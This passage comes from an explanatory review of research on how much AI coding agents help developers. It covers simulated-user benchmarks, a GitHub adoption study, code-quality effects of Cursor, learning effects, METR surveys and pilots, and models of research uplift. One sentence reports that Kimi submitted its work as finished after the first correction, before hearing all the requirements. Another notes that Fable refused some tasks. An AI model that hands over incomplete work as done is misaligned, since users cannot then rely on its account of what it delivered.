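| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

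The top two models lost about half their score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third. Kimi usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could give the remaining requirements. With only 75 tasks, the order of the lower three models is uncertain, but the drop for the top two models is too large to be noise.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral user who provides requirements when the agent asks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with that user, 4 to 7 points more than with the demanding user when the same model played both. Most of the fall from around 50% must therefore be due to something other than the user revealing requirements slowly. The simulated user may omit details when it rephrases the instructions, and the agents also had extra duties, such as saving a plan and committing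 each revision.

The researchers used a language model to label the causes of failure in 287 failed runs. Coding mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and another 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned. Such omissions are especially risky because the original tests expect exact names and interfaces. In one task, the agent had to let a single network connection carry several streams of data, and the simulated user repeatedly corrected the names of functions, settings and counters. A user who only wanted the feature might have accepted the first version.

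### Recorded users and mistaken users

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 109 tasks in *SWE-Together* from 11,260 recordings of real sessions instead of from existing benchmarks. Each task has a recoverable starting point, a clear goal and a result that can be judged. The simulated user has the real user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. After every agent turn, it either sends a message or stays silent. A language model then compares the finished project with a list of goals the researchers fixed in advance, so solutions that exact tests would reject can still earn credit.

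Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per run, while MiniMax 2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, success rate and corrections per run had a correlation of −0.92. Wu and colleagues at Meta take this as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. That is plausible, but the simulated user makes corrections when the work goes wrong, so the two measures partly reflect the same failures. Because the correlation is so strong, the number of corrections also adds little to what the success rates already show.

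Real users can also be vague or mistaken about the cause of a problem. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 13,530 code-changing sessions with a commercial assistant used inside a company. Only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause, and another 53% opened with a clear description but no theory of the cause. The benchmark's simulated user switches between these styles as often as the real users did, and sometimes blames the wrong part of the code.

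The benchmark runs its tests after every turn, so it shows how the ranking changes with the number of turns a user is willing to take. After one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 31.9% of the 72 tasks, Claude Opus 5 25.0% and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. By the fourth turn, Opus 5 led with 76.4%. After eight turns, GPT-6 Astra had solved 81.9%, Opus 5 80.6% and Fable 5.1 76.4%, although Fable's figures include some tasks it refused to do. Fable's 14-task lead over Astra after the first turn had disappeared, and the final differences, at most four tasks, are too small to establish an order.

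Wu and colleagues at Tencent also replaced the changeable user with one who was always clear and right. Three of the four agents they tested then scored higher and finished sooner, while Kimi K3 did slightly worse. A benchmark with an ideal user may therefore make some agents look better than they would with an ordinary user. Even UserSWE's vague user chooses what to report partly from the results of the hidden tests, which is an advantage over real developers, who have to notice faults themselves.

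### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The benchmarks differ in what they check about their simulated users, and some of the checks say little about realism.

| Benchmark | Basis for the simulated user | Evidence about its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | Full text of the issue | Designed to supply information, not to imitate a person |
| Dialogue-SWEBench | Issue text and invented personalities | People found no faults in 97.5% of 120 dialogues, judged on faithfulness to the issue, pursuit of the goal and respect for the user's limits |
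| SWE-Interact | Most common user type in SWE-chat | A side-by-side example with a real session; 12% of failure labels were requirements the user left out |
| SWE-Together | One recorded user per task | Annotators took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time |
| UserSWE | Frequencies of eight ways of speaking in company logs | The mix of styles comes from real sessions, but the researchers designed the rules for what to say |

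The 46% for SWE-Together is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so annotators could not tell the simulated conversations from the real ones. This shows that the simulated conversations look natural, but not that the real user would have said the same thing to a different agent.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested that more directly on 89 recorded sessions. They first gave several simulators the conversation up to each real user reply and asked them to write that reply. A language model scored each simulated reply from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the real one in content and style. SWE-Together's simulator scored 51 and SWE-Interact's scored 35. The researchers' own simulator, which tracks what the user wants and what would prompt each request, scored 53.

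Next they replayed each session with two versions of an agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. The second should do better if the simulated user reacts as the real one would. Its score was

burden-adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

where both counts leave out the opening request. If the agent meets 60% of the goals after two messages and the real user had needed five, it scores 0.6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 1.2, so an agent that needs less steering than the original can exceed 1. The careful agent won 66% of comparisons with the new simulator, 56% with SWE-Together's and 51% with SWE-Interact's. Only the first result is clearly better than chance.

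SWE-Together's simulator was mainly too passive. When an agent took a new path, no recorded message fitted, and in 96% of replays the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. SWE-Interact's simulator asked for extra work, such as another round of checks, in 70% of replays, compared with 52% for Kim and colleagues' new simulator. The comparison may favour the new simulator, because Kim and colleagues designed it themselves and had to supply SWE-Interact's simulator with requirements from their own analysis. Still, none of the simulators reproduced real replies closely.

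Sixteen users of coding agents also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Some thought their simulated selves were too formal or kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

The largest comparisons of simulated users with real people concern customer service rather than programming. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76, while one group of people scored about 93 when compared with the others. More capable models were not always more realistic customers. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at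 once and rarely objected to mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

Another study of shop tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points with the model that played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. In SWE-Interact, which tests coding, the ranking also changed with the model that played the user. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 did. These differences amount to only a few tasks and may be due to chance, but a ranking based on one simulated user is hard to trust when the leading models are this close.

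The kind of user may affect rankings as much as the simulator does. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was brief. Agent Arena's ranking comes from real users. Kim and colleagues' overall ranking agreed with it on nine of the ten pairs of models, and SWE-Together's agreed on eight. A difference of one pair is too small to show that either simulator predicts users' preferences better.

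### Commercial products and benchmark harnesses

People using Claude Code or Codex can interrupt the agent, edit the same files and run the program themselves. SWE-Together's simulated user can't interrupt a turn or change a file, and SWE-Interact's simulated user can inspect files but can't run tests. These limits matter because a third of the SWE-chat sessions ended with code from both the human and the agent.

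Commercial harnesses also differ in how they manage the model, for example in how they decide which earlier text it still sees. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent handed at least one job to another agent. SWE-Together runs every model in opencode, an open-source harness. This makes the models easier to compare, but opencode may not match the product a developer uses. SWE-Interact runs most models in their makers' own harnesses, so its scores reflect both the model and the harness.

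Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that updates can install automatically. They then kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of solved tasks did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Changes to the parts that communicate with the model and manage its context were most often associated with worse results.

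With only fifty tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also had no user in the session. A release that made the agent easier to interrupt or its plans easier to check could help developers even if the agent solved no more benchmark tasks.

An April 2026 post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR's time horizons understated what AI could do because METR ran models in its own harness rather than in Claude Code or Codex. The post now carries a correction, because METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own harness. A METR employee confirmed the tests in a comment. Commenters were surprised by the result because other benchmarks show large differences between harnesses.

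METR's finding concerns agents that work alone. A harness can matter much more when the agent has to find out what the user wants. In Dialogue-SWEBench, new instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score by 24 points with the same tools and simulated user.

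## 2025–2026: effects after the code is written

A benchmark run ends when the tests finish, and METR's first trial ended when a project merged the change. After that, someone has to release the software, other developers have to change the code again, and the people responsible for the code have to understand it.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study by economists at MIT and the Wharton School, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and early 2026. The economists first worked out when each developer had started using an AI tool. For GitHub Copilot, they had confidential usage records from Microsoft. For Claude Code, they looked for the developer's first edit to a CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for the agent. They identified Codex use by the names the tool gives its copies of the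 code.

They paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools, had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks, and had opened a pull request around the same date one year earlier. The pull request matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using agents privately. They then computed

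effect = (adopter's weekly output after ÷ before) − (partner's weekly output after ÷ before)

If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 25 and her partner goes from 10 to 12, the effect is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, or 130%. The table shows averages for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. A release is a numbered, packaged version of a project for people to install.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Docker, a tool without AI |
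|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +12% |

The gain in commits lasted at least 30 weeks. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, it grew after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models contributed to the gain. Claude Code users as a whole opened 146% more pull requests and published 29% more releases.

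Agents that work alone in the cloud added further commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output. The study's headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases are sums of the effects of different tools, estimated on different groups of developers. The 30% is the sum of 10% for autocomplete and 20% for agents working alongside the developer.

### How much of this did AI cause?

Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the results depend on how well the matching worked. Demirer and colleagues checked the matching with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. If Docker has no effect on productivity, its column shows how much of an apparent effect comes from people adopting tools at busy times. Docker may raise productivity, so they treat its numbers as an upper limit on this bias.

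The effects of agents on lines, commits and pull requests far exceed that limit, so agents very probably led developers to write and submit more code. The evidence on releases is much weaker. Based on the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 20% and 12% about one time in seven. Autocomplete also did no better than Docker on releases. Its 11% effect on pull requests at least lies within the wide interval from the randomized company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed.

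The 741% also needs careful interpretation because it averages individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The tenth of adopters who had changed the fewest lines before adoption increased their output by more than 13,000%, while the tenth who had changed the most wrote 3% less. The researchers cap extreme values, which may lower the figure for the busiest group. Developers who already opened the most pull requests opened 9% more, and those who already published the most releases showed no detectable change. These very active developers are probably the study's closest match to METR's participants.

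The release figure covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% as many as the commit figure covers, so the top and bottom rows of the table mostly describe different people. Active developers gained less on every measure, so if the smaller group was more active, part of the drop from 741% to 20% comes from the change of sample. The restriction also excludes anyone who published a first release thanks to AI, so the study could miss some of the benefit.

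Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month, and the number of new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

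These are trends over time, so they can't show that agents caused the changes. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Ratings are also a poor measure of an app that someone made for a few friends, and the data exclude companies' internal software. Still, the data concern whether anybody uses the working code, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### When coding is only part of the job

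Even a very large gain in coding speed can have a small effect on delivery. Suppose a feature takes ten working days, three to write the code and seven to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and release it. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 8.5 days, so the team delivers 1.18 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the feature would still take seven days, or 1.43 times the old speed. In general,

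speed of delivery = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of the time that goes into coding and k is how many times faster coding becomes. However large k gets, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s).

This assumes that the other steps take as long as before. AI could shorten them, for example by drafting tests or finding faults during review, or lengthen them by giving reviewers more code to read. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but their review time rose by 91%. If review took two of the seven days in the example and now takes 91% longer, the feature takes 10.3 days, slightly more than without AI.

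Faros's figures are correlations, and the company benefits if managers believe they need such measurements. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, and a longer review may be worthwhile if each pull request contains more work. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites team telemetry in which review time rose by 441%. This is so far from Faros's figure that the result probably depends heavily on which teams are measured and how.

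In a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, 85% said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew. GitLab sells tools for those later steps.

Demirer and colleagues turned the bottleneck argument into a model in which each stage, from lines of code to releases, combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They chose its two parameters to fit the autocomplete results, which gives

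growth at this stage = [0.75 × (growth at the previous stage)^−3 + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Growth is a multiple here, so 2 means twice as much. The exponent of −3 means that extra code can replace very little of the human effort. If the previous stage produces twice as much, this stage produces 1.43 times as much, and even an unlimited supply from the previous stage raises output to only 1.59 times its original level. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, so by this formula unlimited code would increase releases by about 9%. The measured increase for agents is 20%, so if the model is right, agents must also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the intermediate stages.

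The study models a bottleneck but doesn't show that one exists. It didn't measure how long the developers or their colleagues spent on review. Docker doesn't write code, yet its effects also shrink from lines of code to releases, so some of the decline may come from the measures themselves. Some of the extra code may also belong to personal projects that nobody meant to release.

If human work after coding is the constraint, companies can move people to that work. In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

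### Projects that adopted Cursor

Faster coding can also create work that appears only months later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this delayed work in 806 GitHub projects whose developers had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. The median Cursor project had three contributors, so most were far smaller than the projects in METR's first trial.

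He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They estimated how each project that adopted Cursor would have developed without it, based on the project's own history and the trend among projects that didn't use the tool, and compared this estimate with what happened. The method gives a causal effect only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other projects. The two groups did follow similar trends before adoption, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

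In the first month, commits rose by 55%, and projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. Both gains disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, projects added 29% more lines, while commits rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

The changes in the code lasted longer. He and colleagues ran SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it, on every project each month. Its warnings about possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems rose by 30%. Its complexity score, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Duplicated code did not increase significantly.

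More code brings more warnings, and a further analysis of month-to-month changes suggests that this explains most of the increase in warnings. With code size accounted for, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. But He and colleagues say that their main analysis also adjusted for code size, so it is unclear why the two disagree. The paper's discussion gives yet another figure for complexity, 25%. The estimates fairly consistently show that complexity rose, but they differ on how much.

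The same analysis links complexity to slower work afterwards. According to the paper, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but its coefficient of −0.718 on logarithms implies a reduction of 39% (2^−0.718 = 0.61). At that rate, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. That is too little to cancel the initial surge, and He and colleagues think some developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects kept adding code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, though people are more likely to edit settings when they are busy anyway.

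The early surge may not be entirely due to Cursor. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, people who started using Docker or paid for a GitHub subscription without AI features also had a burst of activity that faded within about five weeks. Some projects may have adopted Cursor at the start of a busy period. Also, 382 of the 806 projects showed signs of other AI tools, and some of the matched projects probably used them too, so the comparison isn't with programming by hand.

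SWE-bench discards each patch after scoring it, so a patch that makes the next ten changes harder costs the model nothing.

### Can the next developer work with the code?

SonarQube's scores only approximate what maintainers care about, which is how hard the code is to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues measured this directly in *Echoes of AI* (2025). In late 2024, they had volunteers add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. They then gave the finished code to 75 new participants, who had to extend it without AI and didn't choose whose code they received. In total, 151 people completed a task, 95% of them professional developers.

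The new participants took about as long with AI-assisted code as with code written by hand, and the quality of their own additions did not differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it harder to understand. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. In a further analysis, scores appeared slightly better when the original author was a habitual AI user.

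This is good evidence against a large harm, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people for this part of the experiment. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation, 57% for half a standard deviation, and 17% for a fifth. The times were also imprecise, since nearly half of all participants took breaks and many of them later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. The analysis leaves out anyone who never submitted a working solution, so it would miss cases where the code made people give up.

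Borg and colleagues randomly assigned who received which code, but not who used AI to write it. They let people work in the way they preferred, partly so that nobody would secretly break the rules. Those who used AI included more Java beginners and fewer advanced programmers, so differences in the code may reflect the developers' skill as well as their use of AI. The further analysis adjusted for skill and AI habits, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

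The same problem affects the favourable result from the first part, where the median time was 30.7% lower with AI and the estimated reduction for habitual users was 55.9%. Both figures resemble those from the early Copilot trials, but they are correlations, and people who liked working with AI may have been faster for other reasons.

The results don't necessarily contradict those from the Cursor projects. Borg's participants added one feature using 2024 assistants, mostly before agents became common, while He and colleagues followed whole projects for months. Extra complexity may become a burden only as features accumulate. All the code that Borg and colleagues handed on had already passed the application's acceptance tests, so an automated grader would have given every version the same score, however long the next person needed to extend it.

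### What programmers learn

Reviewers of AI-written code need the skills to read it and find its faults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, tested whether programmers acquire those skills when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone used Trio for two short coding tasks and then took a quiz on it. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and nobody could use it for the quiz.

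The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The difference was greatest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant could have saved.

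Because the trial assigned AI access at random, the lower scores are causal evidence that AI reduced learning in this setting. But participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would persist or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write all the code finished fastest but scored below 40% on average. Those who relied on it to fix their errors also averaged below 40%. People who asked it to explain concepts and then wrote the code themselves averaged at least 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and only those who let it write everything were faster.

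That comparison shows only a correlation, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Each pattern also describes just a few people. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio or better at learning from the start. To test whether asking about concepts itself protects learning, researchers would have to assign participants at random, for example by giving some of them an assistant that explains but does not write code.

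## 2026: measuring speedup when few developers work without AI

METR's second trial gave unreliable results because many developers were unwilling to work without AI on half of their tasks, or withheld the tasks best suited to AI. Researchers have also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI, the easiest of which is to ask people how much it speeds them up.

### What people say they gain

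Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median estimate was that they worked 3x as fast with AI as without it. When METR asked how much more value they produced with AI, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can raise the speedup figure by changing what people choose to do, as METR describes in its note on task substitution. METR imagines someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the website takes 4 hours instead of 120. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without it, 3.9 times as long. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website, and the website may matter little to the person's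 main work.

Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to estimate. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. METR designed a third question, about fractions of value, to give roughly the same answer as the first, but the answers differed noticeably.

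The main bias comes from people having to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial had forecast for themselves at the time (24% less time, or 1.3x), but the trial measured a slowdown. Asked the same question, respondents gave 2x for March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. If they overestimated the cut in time by about 40 percentage points, as the developers in the first trial did, a reported speed of 3x (67% less time) would be 27% less time, or about 1.4x. Nobody has measured whether the error is still that large.

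METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result, though they may also have overcorrected or done different work. METR also reviewed the seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

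Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. These answers suggest that people value the tools highly, but no one had to give anything up. METR proposes taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give everyone a reason to answer carefully.

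### Letting language models judge the work

Researchers can rely less on workers' impressions by having a language model estimate how long the work would have taken a person without AI. METR's Amy Deng used such estimates to study METR staff's Claude Code sessions. Her note drew on 5,305 transcripts and also counted people's active minutes. If a model estimates six hours and the person spent one, the apparent speedup is 6x.

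Epoch AI reports that the models' estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. With a threefold error in either direction, that 6x could be anything from 2x to 18x. Averaging over thousands of transcripts reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

The larger problem, as with the website, is that METR's staff would not have done all of this work by hand, so Deng treats the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts of agent sessions also leave out the parts of the job that people do without an agent.

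Epoch AI adapted the method to the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It analysed 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. For each pull request, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to reproduce the change without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days when the contributor made commits for that pull request.

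| Quarter | Days with contributions, summed over contributors | At least 12 hours' worth of unaided work | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

A person can't do 24 hours of work in a working day, so days in the last column suggest that AI did much of it. Epoch AI's headline compares 8% in the last quarter with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% is only two days. The rise since late 2025 is better established because it is based on hundreds of days in each quarter.

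The 24-hour threshold is imprecise, however, because the time estimates vary widely. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models' estimates were consistently twice the true time, a day counted as 24 hours would contain only 12 hours of work. The dates are uncertain too, because someone who works for three days and commits everything on the third appears to have done it all that day. Such errors matter less for the trend if they stay the same over time. But if agents now write longer code for the same function, the estimates for later work may be too high.

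Epoch AI also calls its figures an upper bound, for the same reason as Deng. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the tasks themselves. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a set of valuable tasks would take without AI, then timing people who do them with the newest model. The post puts the cost of 50 one-hour tasks at about $10,000 per model. One example task is a simple JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take an unaided programmer 80 hours. If the true figure is 40 hours, the speedup over no AI is only half as large as it seems. But the error cancels when researchers compare two models on the same task, because both speedups are calculated from the same estimate.

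### One task, two models

METR's November 2026 pilot compared two models directly, so it didn't need to estimate how long the work would take without AI. METR asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active time.

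Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The speedup is therefore

8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8

In terms of completion time, that is a reduction of 45% (4.4 ÷ 8 − 1 = −0.45).

Every developer in the pilot can use AI and works on the same assigned task, which avoids most of the second trial's selection problem. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so the result doesn't depend on when a developer considers the work finished. Counting only active human time avoids double counting when agents run in parallel.

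The 1.8 measures how fast people worked, not how fast their scripts ran. In this invented example, the script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and the table shows the average running time after different amounts of work.

| Active hours | With Opus 4.6 | With Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4.4 | 38 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |

After eight hours of work, the scripts made with Fable 5 run in 24 minutes and the others in 30, so the Fable 5 scripts are 1.25 times as fast. But people with Fable 5 got the running time down to 30 minutes in 4.4 hours instead of eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Working time is the better measure of help because improvements usually get harder to find. Cutting the running time from 30 minutes to 24 may take more work than cutting it from 60 to 50.

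The speedup also depends on the chosen level of performance. In the example, Fable 5 users reach the 40-minute level after two hours. Opus 4.6 users reach it after about four hours, assuming steady progress between measurements, so the speedup at that level is 2.0.

When progress is slow, small errors can change the ratio a lot. Suppose people using Fable 5 are cutting one minute per hour when they reach the target. If chance makes the Opus 4.6 group's final result one minute better or worse, the 4.4 hours become 5.4 or 3.4, and the speedup becomes 1.5 or 2.4. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting more participants or comparing the groups at several levels.

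### From two models to no AI

To turn the pilot's 1.8 into a gain over working without AI, one would have to calculate

speedup of Fable 5 over no AI = 1.8 × speedup of Opus 4.6 over no AI

and the second number is unknown for this task. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, the result is 2.7. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, it is 1.8. If Opus 4.6 slows people to 0.84 times their normal speed, as the tools of early 2025 did in METR's first trial, it is 1.5. Fable 5 would fail to save any time only if people using Opus 4.6 worked at about 0.55 times their unaided speed. That seems unlikely for this kind of task, but a comparison of two models can't rule it out.

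Some participants may have no meaningful figure for work without AI. Someone who doesn't know how to speed up this kind of script might never reach the same result alone, so AI would make the work possible rather than faster.

Comparing two models does answer the question of whether to switch to a newer one, which many companies now face. Researchers could also link a series of trials. If developers worked 1.5 times as fast with the next model as with Fable 5, they would work about 2.7 times as fast with it as with Opus 4.6 on the same task. But the errors from each trial would accumulate, and nobody would have measured the first model's benefit over working without AI.

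A speedup measured on one task is weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's work. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. A trial with a different task could therefore have given a very different speedup. Speeding up a script may suit AI unusually well, because an agent can run the script, check whether it got faster, and try again.

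Measuring speedup in human hours also leaves out the cost of the model. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, twice the cost of eight hours of a developer's time at the $150 hourly rate from METR's first trial. If a new model saves human time by running many more agents, its users get more done per hour but not necessarily more per dollar.

### From more code to more research

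Even if AI helps greatly with coding, research as a whole speeds up less. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa works out how much less. He starts with Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest of his models,

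researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the increase in code and β the share of time that used to go into coding. Eight times as much code therefore gives less than three times as much research.

In the formula, extra code can make up for some other work, as when a researcher runs another experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to choose. Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work.

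| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| To some extent | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers write code 23 times as fast but spend most of their day on other work, so their research output rises less than threefold. If they needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, as in the earlier example of a bottleneck in software delivery, even instant coding would at most double their output of both. Kwa rules out such a strict limit because Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. That argument holds only if the new code is as useful as the old. If three quarters of the new code were useless, useful output would only have doubled.

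To adjust for padding, Kwa uses data from ten developers in METR's first trial to estimate that AI made people write about 1.8 times as many lines per task, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. The uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI also speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. Some extra code does something new but hardly matters. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check.

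Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2x and considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. The result depends more on β, the share of time researchers had spent coding, than on how easily code replaces other work. If that share were only 30%, the simple formula would give 1.9, and at 70% it would give 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

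Progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of overall progress is multiplied by researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77, and the lower uplift of 2.1 speeds it up by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

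### Faster progress at Anthropic

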